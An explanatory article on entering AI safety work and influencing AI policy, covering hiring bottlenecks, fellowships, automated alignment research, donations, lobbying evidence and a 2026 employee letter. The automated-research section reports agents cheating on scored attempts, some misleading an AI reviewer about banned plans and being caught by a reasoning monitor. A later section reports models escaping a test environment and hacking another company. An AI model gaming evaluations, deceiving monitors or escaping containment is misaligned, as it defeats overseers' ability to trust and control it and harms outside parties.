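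Carlsmith took the other downsides seriously. He admitted that he was adding to an existing problem, the concentration of safety-minded people at Anthropic. He agreed with the company beforehand that he would need its approval only for what he wrote about his work there, so that he could still speak freely about AI. He also planned to manage his finances so that he could afford to leave even if his shares lost their value. These precautions don't guarantee that he will notice if his judgement changes, but they make it easier to act if he does.

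80,000 Hours gives similar advice, and adds that companies have sometimes encouraged people applying for safety jobs to try other roles. Applicants can avoid much of this by looking outside these companies first. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute do research and policy work on the same risks without selling AI models. They pay less than the companies and so find it harder to recruit, which makes a good applicant harder to replace.

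## How hard is it to get into AI safety work, and who is needed?

A good applicant is harder to replace when few other people want the job and could do it. In AI safety, this varies greatly by role. Thousands of people apply for research training places, while organisations struggle to find anyone suitable to run their operations.

### The kinds of work

Technical researchers study how AI systems behave and try to make them behave better. One might test whether a new model will help a user build a weapon. Another might train a small model to stop lying, then check whether the same training works on a larger one. Putting such a method into a product is a separate job at the leading AI companies, according to people interviewed by MATS Research, which runs a well-known fellowship. The engineer has to reduce a model's harmful answers without making it worse at coding or following instructions.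 People can't learn this work outside the companies, which mostly give it to engineers they already employ.

Policy staff work on the rules for AI. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* lists their aims as strong safeguards for the most powerful models, incentives to build safer systems, and coordination where it would help. Day to day, they write memos, meet officials and explain technical matters to non-experts. Information security staff protect AI models and the computers that run them from theft and tampering.

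Operations staff handle contracts, payroll, offices and recruitment. Some do fieldbuilding, which includes organising fellowships, advising people on careers and helping donors choose where to give. Communications staff explain the risks to the public and decision-makers, and journalists also hold companies and regulators to account.

Grantmakers decide which projects receive charitable money. They read proposals, look for mistakes and judge whether the applicants could do what they promise. Only about 30 to 60 people worldwide do this for AI safety, and together they give out hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

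### How many people do it

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field has about 1,100 full-time equivalents (one full-time job, or part-time jobs that add up to one), with about 600 in technical work and 500 in other work, such as policy and advocacy. The author listed nearly 120 organisations and research groups, looked at their staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then made an intuitive guess at the number of staff in each.

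Some of the list's guesses look low. It has 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind, but one reader thought DeepMind's team already had more than 40. It also leaves out people who spend only part of their time on safety, such as a researcher who splits the week evenly between developing new alignment methods and measuring models' general performance.

80,000 Hours thinks the true number is a few thousand. Qureshi argues that 1,100 is probably an undercount because it includes only organisations that explicitly describe themselves as working on AI safety. That explains only part of the difference, since the list also includes bodies with a much broader purpose, such as the European AI Office. The 1,100 figure is also a sum of guesses of how many people work at named organisations, while "a few thousand" is a broad judgement of how many people focus on the most important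 risks from AGI, wherever they work. Even a few thousand people is about the same as the staff of one environmental charity, the Nature Conservancy, which has 3,000 to 4,000 employees.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2026. According to the 2025 count's estimates, the technical workforce had been growing by about 21% a year and the rest by about 30%. If that continued, the same organisations and new ones like them would have nearly 1,400 staff in 2026.

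The 2025 count's estimates for earlier years are much higher than those in the 2022 version, partly because the method changed. The 2022 version assumed that each organisation began with one person and grew steadily, whereas the 2025 version used each organisation's current staff for every year since its founding, which makes the earlier figures larger. The increase is therefore weak evidence for one reader's suspicion that the 2025 count is too low by between a third and a half.

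### The usual way in

Most newcomers start with an introductory course or reading list. Matt Beard, a career adviser at 80,000 Hours, recommends a couple of dozen hours of reading and listening, which takes under two months at half an hour a day. The aim is to be able to convince a professional in a 30-minute conversation that one understands the main problems and a few possible solutions. Applicants also need some opinions of their own, however tentative, because employers will ask for them.

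The next step is to make something that other people can see. A programmer might repeat a published experiment on a newer model, and a law student might write a response to a think tank's report. 80,000 Hours surveyed almost 40 AI safety organisations, which consistently advised applicants to publish their work, because employers with a few minutes for each application have little else to judge them by. Spending a weekend on such a project can also show people whether they like the work.

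Many people then apply for a fellowship, which usually lasts about three months, though some fellows continue for another six to twelve. After that they look for a job, a place on a PhD programme, or a grant to do research on their own.

People don't have to take these steps in order. An accountant, for example, can apply directly for a finance job at a safety organisation, because these organisations often hire finance and legal staff from outside the field. Someone who wants to influence American policy will probably have to live in Washington for a while, and some government jobs require citizenship, a security clearance or a particular degree.

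### The odds of getting a fellowship, and then a job

According to a spring 2026 review of the field's hiring needs, many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. MATS is less selective, but its acceptance rate has fallen from about 15% around 2024 to 4–7% more recently.

An applicant's chance of getting into a programme with a 3% acceptance rate may be higher or lower than 3%, because some applicants have published relevant research and others applied on a whim. Many also apply to several programmes. Someone with an independent 3% chance at each of ten fellowships would have a 26% chance of getting at least one. In practice the chances aren't independent, because a weakness that leads one programme to reject an applicant will often lead others to do the same, but programmes have different selection criteria.

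Rejection is also weak evidence that a person is unsuitable. Some programmes receive thousands of applications per round, so reviewers have little time for each, and even the best assessment methods predict job performance only moderately well. However, several fellowships have accepted fewer people than they had room for, evidently because their organisers thought the remaining applicants weren't good enough. Adding places wouldn't necessarily let more people in.

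Despite this selectivity, organisers expected 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026, about twice the workforce in the 2025 count. At the growth rates above, the organisations in that count would add about 280 jobs in a year, fewer than half of them technical. If the field is really three times as large as that count and growing equally fast, it would add a little over 800.

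The comparison makes the odds look worse than they are. Existing staff leave and free up jobs. Some fellows return to a degree or an old job, and some fellowships are short or part-time. Some people are also counted more than once. Of 647 people who had completed one of nine late-stage fellowships, 21.5% had done another such fellowship at some point. Still, there are clearly far more trained newcomers than permanent research jobs for them.

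MATS's results sound much more encouraging. It reports that about 80% of the people who took part before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, and that 10% founded an organisation. The data on the 647 former fellows also suggest about 80%, although the person who compiled them gave several reasons to doubt that figure.

These figures cover people who had got through a very selective process at programmes with good reputations, and many of them started before the number of fellows grew so large. The figures also don't show that the fellowship led people into safety work, because someone good enough for MATS might have found such work without it.

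"Working in AI safety" can also mean living on a series of short grants. MATS followed up 18 fellows from one group five months after they finished an extension of the programme. A third were doing independent research, 22% were PhD students, about 17% worked at established organisations and 17% were unemployed. Counting the first three groups as working in the field gives 72%, not far from the encouraging 80%, but only three people had a job at an established organisation.

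Three people were also unemployed, and with a sample this small, the true rate for similar fellows could plausibly be from about 4% to 41%. MATS attributed the unemployment partly to there being fewer safety jobs than researchers who wanted one. Anyone deciding whether to apply should therefore find out what recent fellows are doing a year later and who is paying them.

### Too few people to supervise them

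AI safety organisations say they need more people, yet they turn many away. To find out why, John Teichman of MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last three months of 2025. MATS concluded that technical organisations are short of senior people who can supervise juniors, and that this limits hiring even when there is money for it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team has two senior researchers who can each supervise three juniors properly. Once it has six juniors, it will reject a promising seventh even if a donor offers to pay the salary, but it would still hire someone who could work alone from the first week. Outsiders would see an organisation that advertises jobs, complains that it can't fill them and rejects hundreds of clever graduates.

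The shortage also affects how organisations hire. A bad hire uses up supervision they can't spare, so they rely heavily on having worked with a candidate or on the word of a colleague they trust. Academic references count for little because, as one interviewee complained, every professor calls their students brilliant. Fellowships are valuable largely because a mentor watches a fellow work for months and can then recommend them. Some employers found even three months too short to tell whether someone can work independently or does well only under close supervision.

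Some larger organisations had the opposite problem. They had enough supervisors, but internal limits on staff numbers stopped them from hiring.

MATS describes its report as a synthesis of impressions rather than a quantitative study, and few of the interviews were about policy. MATS also runs a fellowship, so it has an interest in finding that fellowships are useful. But its finding about supervisors is less flattering, because it implies that training more juniors won't help much unless some become supervisors.

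One way around the problem is to become a research manager, who helps other researchers plan and finish their work. A good research manager needn't be an outstanding researcher. Someone who is organised, patient and fairly good at research could enable a team to take on several juniors, and might achieve more that way than by competing with them for the same jobs.

### Shortages outside research

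The 2026 review gathered what organisations had published about hiring over roughly three years. It found shortages in several other kinds of work, though the evidence varies in quality.

Operations jobs seem to be among the hardest to fill, especially senior ones such as head of operations. A vacancy at that level can stop an organisation from growing because nobody has time to recruit more researchers. Organisations want experienced people who share their aims, but they mostly find committed juniors or experienced people who know little about AI safety.

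AI safety organisations have many applicants but too few suitable ones. Many openings for generalists reportedly attract hundreds of applications, almost none of which meet the organisation's expectations. An office manager who reads that the field badly needs operations staff may therefore still be rejected quickly. Such applicants often lack knowledge of the field, and they have few opportunities to gain it. Organisers expected only about 300 places on non-research fellowships in 2026.

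Students who run university AI safety groups would be natural recruits for this work, but most would rather become researchers, partly because they are studying computer science and partly because research usually pays better.

Policy employers want people who understand both the technology and government. MATS's interviewees said that many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist, what regulators can do or how a law gets made, and that people learn much of this only by working in government. An official with ten years in a ministry and a few months of reading about AI may therefore be more useful than a machine-learning graduate who has only read about government. The review's author was least confident about this part, because policy organisations publish very little about whom they need.

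Nearly half of the jobs at AI companies on 80,000 Hours' job board asked for security skills, and few programmes train people in security for this field. But AI models are becoming much better at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, and nobody knows how this will change the demand for human specialists.

People disagree about how much experience grantmakers need. 80,000 Hours has said that people usually move into grantmaking after becoming experts in a field. But one former grantmaker took such a job soon after graduate school, and another has argued that even junior staff can improve a funder's strategy. Critics reply that some of the people who now fund political advocacy have hardly done any themselves. The field may also need more leaders and founders, but the evidence is anecdotal.

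The review was written by someone who had worked around AI safety for only four months, and it drew heavily on a few organisations that publish a lot, including MATS, so it adds little independent support for MATS's findings. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, provides some support from outside that group. He told Qureshi in May 2026 that when 80,000 Hours surveyed organisations about their biggest shortages, many named operations. He also considers communications a huge bottleneck.

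### Whether three months is enough

Todd said in the same interview that people can move into operations, communications or policy "in just a couple of months", even without a background in AI. He recommended a guide by Beard, titled as a way into AI safety in three months. Beard makes the more qualified claim that people from many backgrounds can do this if they are efficient and driven.

The guide covers the steps already described and adds advice on how to apply. Beard suggests sending a quarter of applications to dream jobs, half to the jobs that suit the applicant best, and the rest to safer jobs that would teach them something useful. He also urges applicants to talk to people who already do the work, since half an hour with one of them may teach more than a month of studying alone. Todd suggests asking what one should do in the next three months to become the best candidate for a particular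 role.

Some people do manage it this quickly. *How I switched careers from software engineer to AI policy* is by someone who expected in the summer of 2023 to need several years to build up skills and contacts, but got a job in AI policy three months after leaving software engineering. The writer concluded that this was "somewhat easy" for people who take the initiative and accept some trade-offs, but warned that the story might not apply to anyone else.

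Beard's main evidence is that almost everyone he advised who found work in AI safety had followed these steps. This is weak evidence about a person's chances, because he doesn't report how many people followed the steps and found nothing. His statement would still be true if 50 people succeeded and 500 failed after following the same steps. 80,000 Hours could make the claim much easier to judge by recording when each person it advises starts looking for work and what they are doing three, six and twelve months later.

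Most people who want to become AI safety researchers probably can't do so in three months. A three-month fellowship would take up all of that time, not counting the reading, the project or the wait for a decision. About three-quarters of MATS fellows now continue into an extension of six to twelve months, so even a successful applicant may spend nine to fifteen months in training before looking for a longer-term job.

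Three months is more realistic for somebody who already has a skill an organisation is short of and lacks only knowledge of AI safety. A press officer, a security engineer or a civil servant could start applying at once and do the reading in the evenings. But the 2026 review describes moving from a senior business job into AI safety operations as taking enormous effort, and Beard accepts that people without much relevant experience may first need a year in an ordinary job to gain it.

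It is sensible for most people to read about the field, finish one project and send some applications before quitting their job. If nobody shows interest, they have lost some evenings and can ask for feedback. Someone who quits first and is still looking after a year has also lost a year's salary, and may have to take the first job on offer.

### Whether AI will do the research instead

Even a newcomer who gets in might find that AI can already do the work. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have begun to test this. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that AI agents outperformed human researchers on one open problem, how to train a strong model when the only supervisor is a weaker one.

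Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tried a wider range of problems. They chose ten common faults in AI models, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken belief, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 looked for a way to train it out of a small model.

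Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a method and wrote it up. Another AI model checked the method against the rules, which banned using the test questions or copying the behaviour of a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, received a score and shared the result with the other agents. The agents repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

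A method's score on each test was the share of the possible improvement it achieved. For example, training that raised a model from 40% to 70% closed half of the gap to 100%, so it scored 0.5. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of their scores on three to five tests. Because a geometric mean multiplies the scores together, a method that failed to improve the model on just one test scored zero overall. Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

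According to Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people who had worked in technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years and had each written a paper on at least one of the faults. The recruits proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten faults, and the team carried out each proposal. For each of the seven faults, the agents' best method beat the best human proposal, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

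| | Human researchers | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to eight hours per idea | Up to 48 hours, with five agents at once |
| Attempts | One version of each idea | Roughly 150 scored methods for each fault |
| Feedback | None before the final score | A score after every method |
| Cost of labour | $150 an hour | About $4 an hour for each agent |

The humans had to get a method right without running it, which is not how researchers work. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison. They add that the agents' result is biased upwards because it is the best of about 150 noisy scores, some of which will be high by luck. They see the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose or build the tests, agents find promising methods, and people refine those methods.

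Anthropic reports that in the tests of deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%. But the 20% is the average of six researchers' proposals, while the 85% is for the agents' best methods. Anthropic also says that the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human one. That would put the best human proposal at roughly 65–70%, which is impressive for a single attempt with no feedback.

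Newcomers will find the cost harder to dismiss. Five agents running for 48 hours at $4 an hour each cost $960, not counting the chips, while one researcher costs $1,200 for eight hours at the study's rate. When a problem has a clear score and each attempt takes half an hour, an organisation has little reason to pay a junior researcher to try one method after another.

Chen and colleagues also gave some agents a human idea to start from, but this made little difference across 30 runs with an idea and 30 without. All the agents had read the same survey of human research, so the result doesn't show that they had no use for such research. When they worked on the fault of giving in to a user's beliefs, 98% of their proposals built on one technique that people had already published. In a single run on the same fault without the survey, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%.

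### What the agents can't yet be trusted with

An agent can search this way only if someone has already built a good test. A new or very rare fault has no test. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days, which makes each attempt slow and expensive. The paper's title limits its claim to "well-characterized" failures, whereas the version on Anthropic's blog had a broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

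Aleksandr Bowkis, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues are more pessimistic about the rest of alignment research. They argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that many important tasks are vague and hard to check. An example might be judging whether a set of experiments shows that a new model is safe. Even if agents weren't trying to deceive anyone, they could produce convincing work on such tasks that contains a serious mistake neither people nor other agents notice. A company might then release a dangerous model because it was confident that the model was safe.

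Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method to get a higher score by chance, but in eight it tried to mislead the AI reviewer about a banned plan. None of the methods the paper reports came from cheating. The monitor that caught the cheating could read the agents' reasoning, where they often stated what they were doing. Anthropic warns that future models' reasoning may reveal less.

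The people who hire safety researchers expect these changes to favour experience. MATS Research heard that senior engineers get much more out of AI tools than juniors do, because they notice and correct badly designed code that juniors often accept and somebody has to rewrite later. Organisations expected to need fewer juniors to carry out technical work within two to five years, and to put more value on "research taste", meaning the ability to pick promising questions, keep a project to a sensible size and decide what to do next without constant guidance.

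These are forecasts by busy managers, and MATS hadn't formally checked how accurate the predictions in its 2024 report were. The forecasts are plausible, but the managers didn't solve the problem of how newcomers will develop judgement if agents run the experiments. Researchers have traditionally developed it by running many experiments for someone more senior. Newcomers would need another way to learn, and the senior people who could teach them are already the scarcest in the field.

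Newcomers can still contribute if there is more worthwhile research than people to direct it. Wen and colleagues think alignment research currently has far more exciting directions than researchers to pursue them. A newcomer who can use agents to test twenty ideas in a week, and can tell which results to believe, may be more useful than a newcomer was five years ago. One who has learned only to implement other people's ideas will probably be less useful.

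Chen carried out the study as a fellow at Anthropic. The agents proposed the methods and ran the training, but Chen and colleagues had to decide which faults to study, check that the tests measured them, and work out how an agent might cheat.

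## What can people do without changing careers?

Most people who worry about AI will never work on it for a living, but they can still help with spare money or time. Benjamin Todd told Qureshi that the best options for people who keep their current jobs are to donate, spread ideas, and build political support for a pause, since he thought AI companies were unlikely to pause voluntarily. The value of each option depends on what other people do, such as the researcher whose salary a donor pays or the legislator who takes a call.

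### Giving money

A donation makes a difference if it pays for worthwhile work that the organisation couldn't otherwise afford and that no other donor would have funded. Todd's example is METR, a non-profit that tests what advanced AI models can do and how dangerous they might be. He says it has about 30 promising projects but staff for only one or two a quarter. At that rate the list would take about four to eight years to finish, and by then many projects would be about models that nobody uses any more.

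Todd gives this as a reason to donate, but by itself it shows only that METR is short of staff. Donations solve that problem only if METR can use them to hire people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an extra researcher costs $300,000 a year and completes two more projects. A gift of $1,000 then pays for 1/150 of a project. If METR can't find anyone suitable, the $1,000 goes unspent. This could easily happen, because experienced people who can supervise others are scarce throughout the field. Donations could still help METR compete with AI companies' salaries. A donor can ask METR what it would do with another $100,000, and whether it has lost good candidates because it couldn't pay them enough.

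The effect of a donation also depends on what other donors would do. If a large foundation was going to cover METR's budget anyway, a small gift mostly saves the foundation money. The donor has then in effect funded whatever the foundation supports next, which may be worse than METR or unrelated to it.

Small donors are harder to replace in politics. American law limits what one person can give a federal candidate to $3,500 per election in 2025–26, so a billionaire can't give the candidate what many small donors could give together. A billionaire can, however, spend unlimited amounts on advertising through a super PAC, a group that campaigns independently of the candidate. Small donors are also useful to organisations that criticise AI companies, because these shouldn't depend on one or two funders with ties to the industry.

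People without time to research where to donate can enter a donor lottery. A hundred people might each put in $1,000, and one of them, chosen at random, decides where the whole $100,000 goes. On average, each person directs as much money as they put in, but the winner has a good reason to spend a week on the decision.

No trial has tested whether donations reduce the risk from AI, and it is hard to imagine one. A donor must rely on the same guesses as somebody choosing a safety career, including the guess that the work helps at all. But a donor who changes her mind can stop next month, which is much easier than leaving a profession.

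### Contacting legislators

Few people contact their state legislators, so a handful who do may have a large influence. Because a call takes some effort, the legislator can infer that the caller cares about the issue and may remember it on election day.

In *Call Your Legislator*, Bergan and Cole (2015) tested whether calls from constituents affect how legislators vote. They worked in Michigan with a coalition that wanted every public school to have an anti-bullying policy, and randomly assigned state legislators to receive either no calls or a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls over two weeks. A consulting firm phoned constituents, described the bill, and asked whether they would urge their legislator to vote for it. The firm connected those who agreed directly to the legislator's office. Legislators assigned to receive calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill than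 those assigned none.

Because Bergan and Cole chose the legislators at random, the result can't be due to callers picking politicians who already agreed with them. More calls had no greater effect, although the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate difference. In an earlier experiment in New Hampshire, Bergan studied emails from constituents in favour of smoke-free workplaces (MSUToday, 2023). *Writing Your Representatives*, a review of this research, reports that legislators received only about three emails each and that their support rose by 20 points.

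The closest thing to a replication is a 2020 field experiment by Yan. According to *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023), Yan found no effect when an interest group's employee phoned state legislators, but some evidence that calls from constituents persuaded them. Camp and colleagues ran four experiments on whether lobbyists could win support by supplying facts about a bill, and found no effect.

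| Experiment | What legislators received | Change in support |
|---|---|---|
| Bergan, New Hampshire | About three emails from constituents | Up 20 points |
| Bergan and Cole, Michigan | A target of 22 to 65 calls from constituents | Up 12 points |
| Camp and colleagues, a southern state | A briefing in person from a citizen advocate | Down 1.2 points, not statistically significant |
| Camp and colleagues, a northern state, three experiments | Information from professional lobbyists, mostly by email | Between no change and down 1.4 points, not statistically significant |

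Bergan and Cole counted votes, while Camp and colleagues counted legislators who put their names to a bill or tweeted in favour of it. The citizen advocate's results are still relevant to anyone who plans to explain AI risk to politicians. He was a disabled veteran lobbying for veterans' bills, he knew the legislature well, and he met 22 of the 24 legislators assigned to him. He had more access than most volunteers will get, but his lobbying made no measurable difference. One possible explanation is that he approached legislators as an expert, whereas Bergan and Cole's callers approached them as voters.

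Other experiments gave legislators polling data instead of calls. Butler and Nickerson (2011), in *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?*, surveyed New Mexico voters and sent a random half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators then voted more in line with local opinion. But when Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, offered legislators similar data, few looked at it, and those who did were no better at judging what their constituents thought. A voter's phone call has the advantage that someone in the office has to answer it.

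The Michigan result may not carry over to AI. Bergan (2015), in *constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*, warned that bullying got little press coverage and that the parties had no settled positions on it. He expected calls to have less effect on well-known, divisive issues. A few years ago AI was obscure enough to be comparable to bullying, but by late 2026 it was the subject of summits and a presidential accord.

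Members of Congress are also much harder to reach than state legislators. In 2013 a typical member received 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week. *Writing Your Representatives* estimates that changing the result of one vote takes about 17,000 messages in Michigan and 2.2 million in Congress. The figure for Congress is little more than an educated guess, because it scales up the state experiments by population and then doubles the result to account for the greater attention Congress gets. Still, it suggests that people with one free evening would do better to start with their state legislature, especially since California and New York have already passed laws on the most powerful AI models.

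A congressional office can probably use a message about a particular bill more easily than a general expression of fear. When Republicans tried to repeal the Affordable Care Act in 2017, one office sorted the people who wrote and called into three groups: those who wanted to keep the law, those who supported the repeal bill, and those who thought the bill didn't go far enough. Someone who said only that they were worried about healthcare would not have fit into any of these groups.

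### Joining a campaign

Some campaigners want far more than a state law. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for an international agreement to stop anyone from building superintelligence. They ask readers to contact their representatives, talk to other people about the danger, and pledge to march in Washington if 100,000 people make the same pledge. The condition is sensible because a march of 200 people could make the cause look weaker than it is, and few people would want to join one that small.

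PauseAI asks people to write to and meet politicians, hand out leaflets, join protests and start local groups. One volunteer, who started a group after a year of growing anxiety, also met several politicians. Stacey Travers, an Arizona state representative, drafted and introduced a bill on AI safety transparency after a single meeting. The volunteer's member of Congress said at one public meeting that America must beat China, but at a later one he said he was interested in a global treaty.

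This is one activist's account, and we can't tell from it how many other volunteers had meetings that led to nothing. Most introduced bills also never become law. But the account fits the evidence that state politicians hear from few constituents about most subjects. A committed person can apparently get a bill written, which is more than most worried people expect.

Better evidence about protests comes from the American Tea Party. Andreas Madestam and colleagues compared places where it rained on the day of the movement's first big rallies, in April 2009, with places where it stayed dry. Rain kept people at home but had no other obvious connection with politics. Where it stayed dry, more people protested, more voted Republican the next year, and representatives voted more conservatively. The protests seem to have worked partly by recruiting people who kept campaigning afterwards. However,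 campaigners for an AI pause don't have a major party ready to take up their demands, as the Tea Party did.

### Speaking publicly

People can also try to change what others believe. Todd thinks even correcting misconceptions on social media is useful, because everyone is talking about AI but very few have absorbed what is happening. In theory, better-informed voters ask more of their politicians, and people who hear a friend take the risk seriously feel less foolish taking it seriously themselves.

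People may agree with a warning about AI and then do nothing. *Experiments in Advocacy* (2023), a review of research on campaigning by the education group 50CAN, found that negative messages can shift public opinion but also make people less willing to act together. It recommends that campaigners say something about themselves, adapt the request to the listener, and tell people what their help achieved. A nurse who explains why she wrote to her senator and how the senator replied follows this advice better than someone who posts an estimate of the chance of extinction.

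50CAN also recommends unexpected speakers. Listeners may assume that a professional campaigner would be alarmed whatever the facts, but employees who warn about their own company's product have something to lose. In July 2026, more than a thousand employees gave such a warning together.

### The employees' letter

Stan (2026) reported on 28 July, in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, that 1,134 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signers warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. No company or country wants to slow down alone, because its rivals would overtake it. The signers therefore asked the US government to back international work on technical and political tools that would make it possible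 to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research.

The frontier lab employees who signed the open letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, praised this choice because people could sign without agreeing on how large the danger was or whether it was time to act. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* shows how much the signers disagreed. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because having a plan was better than panicking in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped new rules wouldn't become excessive.

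Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within about a day. This may not have been a success for the staff, since many of the signers ran the companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Endorsing the letter also committed the companies to little, because it called for government action. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta declined to comment and Google didn't immediately reply.

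The letter had some direct effects. Within about a week, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published *How to pace the US frontier*, which proposed ways to do within the United States what the signers wanted done internationally. In September, Amodei repeated the letter's central phrase in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Leaders of other large AI companies supported him, as Gibson (2026) describes in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*.

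OpenAI, which endorsed the idea, announced in August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported. In late September it paused training of its most capable models again, according to the Associated Press, and shelved a planned release, according to Reuters. Both pauses were voluntary, though Todd had thought in May that companies were unlikely to pause voluntarily.

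On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* describes it as a one-page document with no enforceable requirements. The companies promised internal controls, a safety team, outside audits and a board committee to check that problems get fixed. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House published deadlines for these promises, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to set up the safety team and hire an auditor by the end of December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027.

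President Trump refused to slow AI down. He vowed on the day of the accord never to "stifle" it, the Associated Press reported. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported a few days later that he had also rejected calls for cooperation with China, even though he and Xi Jinping had agreed in September to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. His officials kept negotiating, however. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported in mid-November that the channel still wasn't working, but the two countries planned to discuss how to warn each other of safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems.

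### Whether the letter or the break-ins mattered more

The employees' letter may have prompted their companies and the government to act, but so may OpenAI's disclosure the week before that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company.

To separate the letter's influence from the break-in's, we can compare what each would have led people to do. The letter called for tools that would let governments slow the whole industry. The break-in gave companies a reason to stop their own models from reaching systems they shouldn't, and to pause until they could. Most of what happened fits the break-in better. Press reports linked OpenAI's pauses to its security incidents. The accord's controls are meant to ensure that models don't "access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", and the published terms include no way to slow anyone down. Altman said on the day of the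 letter that the industry might have to pace AI development, but he was explaining what his company's runaway models had made him think about.

The talks with China come closest to the international effort that the signers wanted, but American and Chinese officials had resumed discussing AI in May, two months before the letter. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) attributed AI's place at the top of the September agenda to concern about catastrophic risks, a concern that both the letter and the incidents had increased.

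The letter probably mattered most because it gave people a response to the incidents. The political scientist John Kingdon argued that a crisis briefly makes governments willing to consider proposals they would normally ignore, and that people with a proposal ready benefit most. The organisers probably started collecting signatures before OpenAI's disclosure, since it is hard to recruit a thousand people from rival companies in a week. The letter might have got only a day of news coverage if the break-in hadn't happened, but it might also have influenced what Amodei and Altman called for and when.

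Most readers could not have signed the letter, but they can time their own requests the same way. They can draft a clear request to a state legislator in advance and send it the morning after the next incident, when the legislator is more likely to read it.

### Whether public worry has changed policy

Public concern about AI in the United States has barely changed since 2023, according to Pew's surveys, while the pauses, the accord and the agreement with China all came in 2026, so steady concern can't explain their timing. It may explain why politicians and companies felt they had to do something once the incidents made the news, because an already uneasy public was unlikely to forget them.

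Politicians can also ignore the public when it agrees with campaigners. Common Dreams reported in September that 68% of US voters backed a bill to pause AI, and the president promised the opposite a few weeks later. This is not unusual. In *Does the U.S. Congress Respond to Public Opinion on Trade?*, Lee, Pomirchy and Schonfeld studied members of Congress before the 1993 vote on the North American Free Trade Agreement. They found no sign that members changed their positions as opinion in their districts shifted, even though the agreement was constantly in the news. Interest groups seemed to have more influence.

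Voters may have more effect by choosing different politicians than by trying to persuade the ones in office. Matsusaka (2025) compared state legislators' votes on particular laws with their constituents' votes on the same laws in referendums. Legislators facing competitive elections weren't reliably more likely to vote the way their constituents did. The evidence better fit the theory that voters get their way by electing people who already share their views. If the same is true of AI policy, volunteering for a candidate who takes the risk seriously could achieve more than writing to a politician who doesn't.

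Public unease about AI can produce a lot of political activity without much of it addressing human extinction, the danger that worries safety researchers most. The Congress elected in November 2026 will provide a test. Democrats won both houses and take control in January 2027. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks what members plan to investigate. The plans announced in late November included Google's treatment of schools that switch off AI for their pupils, exports of Nvidia's chips to China, and the government's use of surveillance technology. These are serious subjects, but none of them concerns extinction.

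### The nuclear freeze

Americans have organised on a much larger scale before against another possible catastrophe, nuclear war. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an arms-control researcher, proposed a freeze, under which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. On 12 June 1982 up to a million people gathered in New York to support disarmament. That autumn, voters approved a freeze in nine of the ten states that held referendums on it. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution in favour of a freeze in May 1983, by 278 votes to 149, but the Senate rejected the proposal.

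The nuclear freeze movement never achieved a freeze. Ronald Reagan opposed it and won 49 states in the 1984 election. Yet in 1987 he and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed a treaty that abolished a whole class of nuclear missiles, which went further than a freeze on those weapons would have.

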